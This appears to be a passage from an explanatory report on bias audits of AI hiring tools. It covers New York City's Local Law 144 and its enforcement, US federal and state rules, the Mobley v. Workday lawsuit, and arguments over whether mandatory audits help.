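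The employer publishes a summary with the selection rate and impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic category, and each combination of the two. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. This can hide a gap among the highest scorers. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 52 men and 48 women score above the median. The published impact ratio for women is 0.92. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 14 of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 6/14, or 0.43.

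The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although the employer may face a claim under other laws. The audit does not cover age or disability, and it does not examine the training data or whether the scores predict good work. Auditors may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, even though these groups include some of the people the tool is most likely to serve poorly.

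The city's rules further limit which tools need an audit. A tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion or lets it override human judgement. An employer that says its recruiters weigh the score equally with other criteria needs no audit. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found only 18 published audits. They could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because each employer decides for itself whether its tool is covered.

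Enforcement of New York City's Local Law 144 has been weak. The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025 and called it "ineffective", as the law firm DLA Piper reported in *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies. The Comptroller's auditors found 17 potential cases among the same companies, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). Timko and Schmidt add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department handled complaints inconsistently and did little to look for violations on its own. The department has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

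### Federal and state rules in the United States

The federal government has largely withdrawn from disparate-impact enforcement. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give it low priority. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, then told its staff to close complaints based only on disparate impact. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money, and the federal consumer-finance regulator has moved to do the same for credit. But an executive order can't repeal the 1991 Act, so job applicants can still sue employers themselves.

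States have moved the other way. California's civil rights regulator issued rules, in force since October 2025, that apply existing employment discrimination law to automated systems. Employers must keep the data from these systems for four years. In court, the quality of an employer's bias testing and its response to the results can count for or against the employer. The rules therefore give employers a reason to test but don't specify a particular test. State legislators were considering further testing and transparency duties in July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026). In Illinois, amendments in force since January 2026 require employers to tell people about their use of AI in employment decisions and ban its discriminatory use (National Law Review, 2026).

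Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 that would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The legislature postponed the law and then, in May 2026, replaced it before it took effect. The new law is narrower, relies mainly on notices, explanations and human review, and is due to start in January 2027.

The most important lawsuit is *Mobley v. Workday*, over software that many employers use to screen applicants. *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit* (Hale, 2026) describes an applicant's claim that the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers had considered him. In 2024, a federal judge in California decided that a vendor could be liable as the employers' agent, and in 2025 she allowed applicants aged 40 and over to pursue a disparate-impact claim together. Neither ruling settled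 whether the software discriminates. If the agency argument succeeds, applicants could challenge a vendor's model without suing each employer that used it.

### Do mandatory audits help?

Ragnedda and Ruiu argue that an audit can do harm if it begins after an institution has chosen what to predict. They call this "bias laundering," in which a political choice becomes a technical target and is then presented to the public with an auditor's approval. They want audits to establish who defined the problem, who controls the system, who benefits, who suffers from its errors, and who can contest a decision.

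The health-care algorithm selected Black patients more often than White patients, so a New York-style audit would have given White patients an impact ratio of about 0.64 and wrongly identified them as the disadvantaged group.

The argument for mandatory audits is that someone has to collect evidence of bias, since people rejected because of a badly chosen threshold usually have no way of knowing it. The pymetrics records lacked many applicants' race, partly because employers could choose whether to let the vendor ask for it. Napolitano points out that the Facebook case came to light only because a campaign group, Global Witness, investigated.

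There is little evidence so far for this benefit. The most informative findings about real systems came from researchers and campaigners rather than compulsory audits, and New York's published ratios are too few and too coarse to replace that work. Requiring detailed records looks more valuable than requiring a published score. If the records show each applicant's group, score and outcome for each job, a later investigator can test for problems the original auditor never considered, including a badly chosen label.

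Under the AI Act, the public will not see a provider's bias profile, but the Digital Omnibus confirms that national equality bodies can obtain a system's compliance documents through the authorities that supervise the market. They could then question the choice of target as well as the test results, but only if the provider has recorded its real reasons for that choice and the equality body has staff who can read a bias profile critically.
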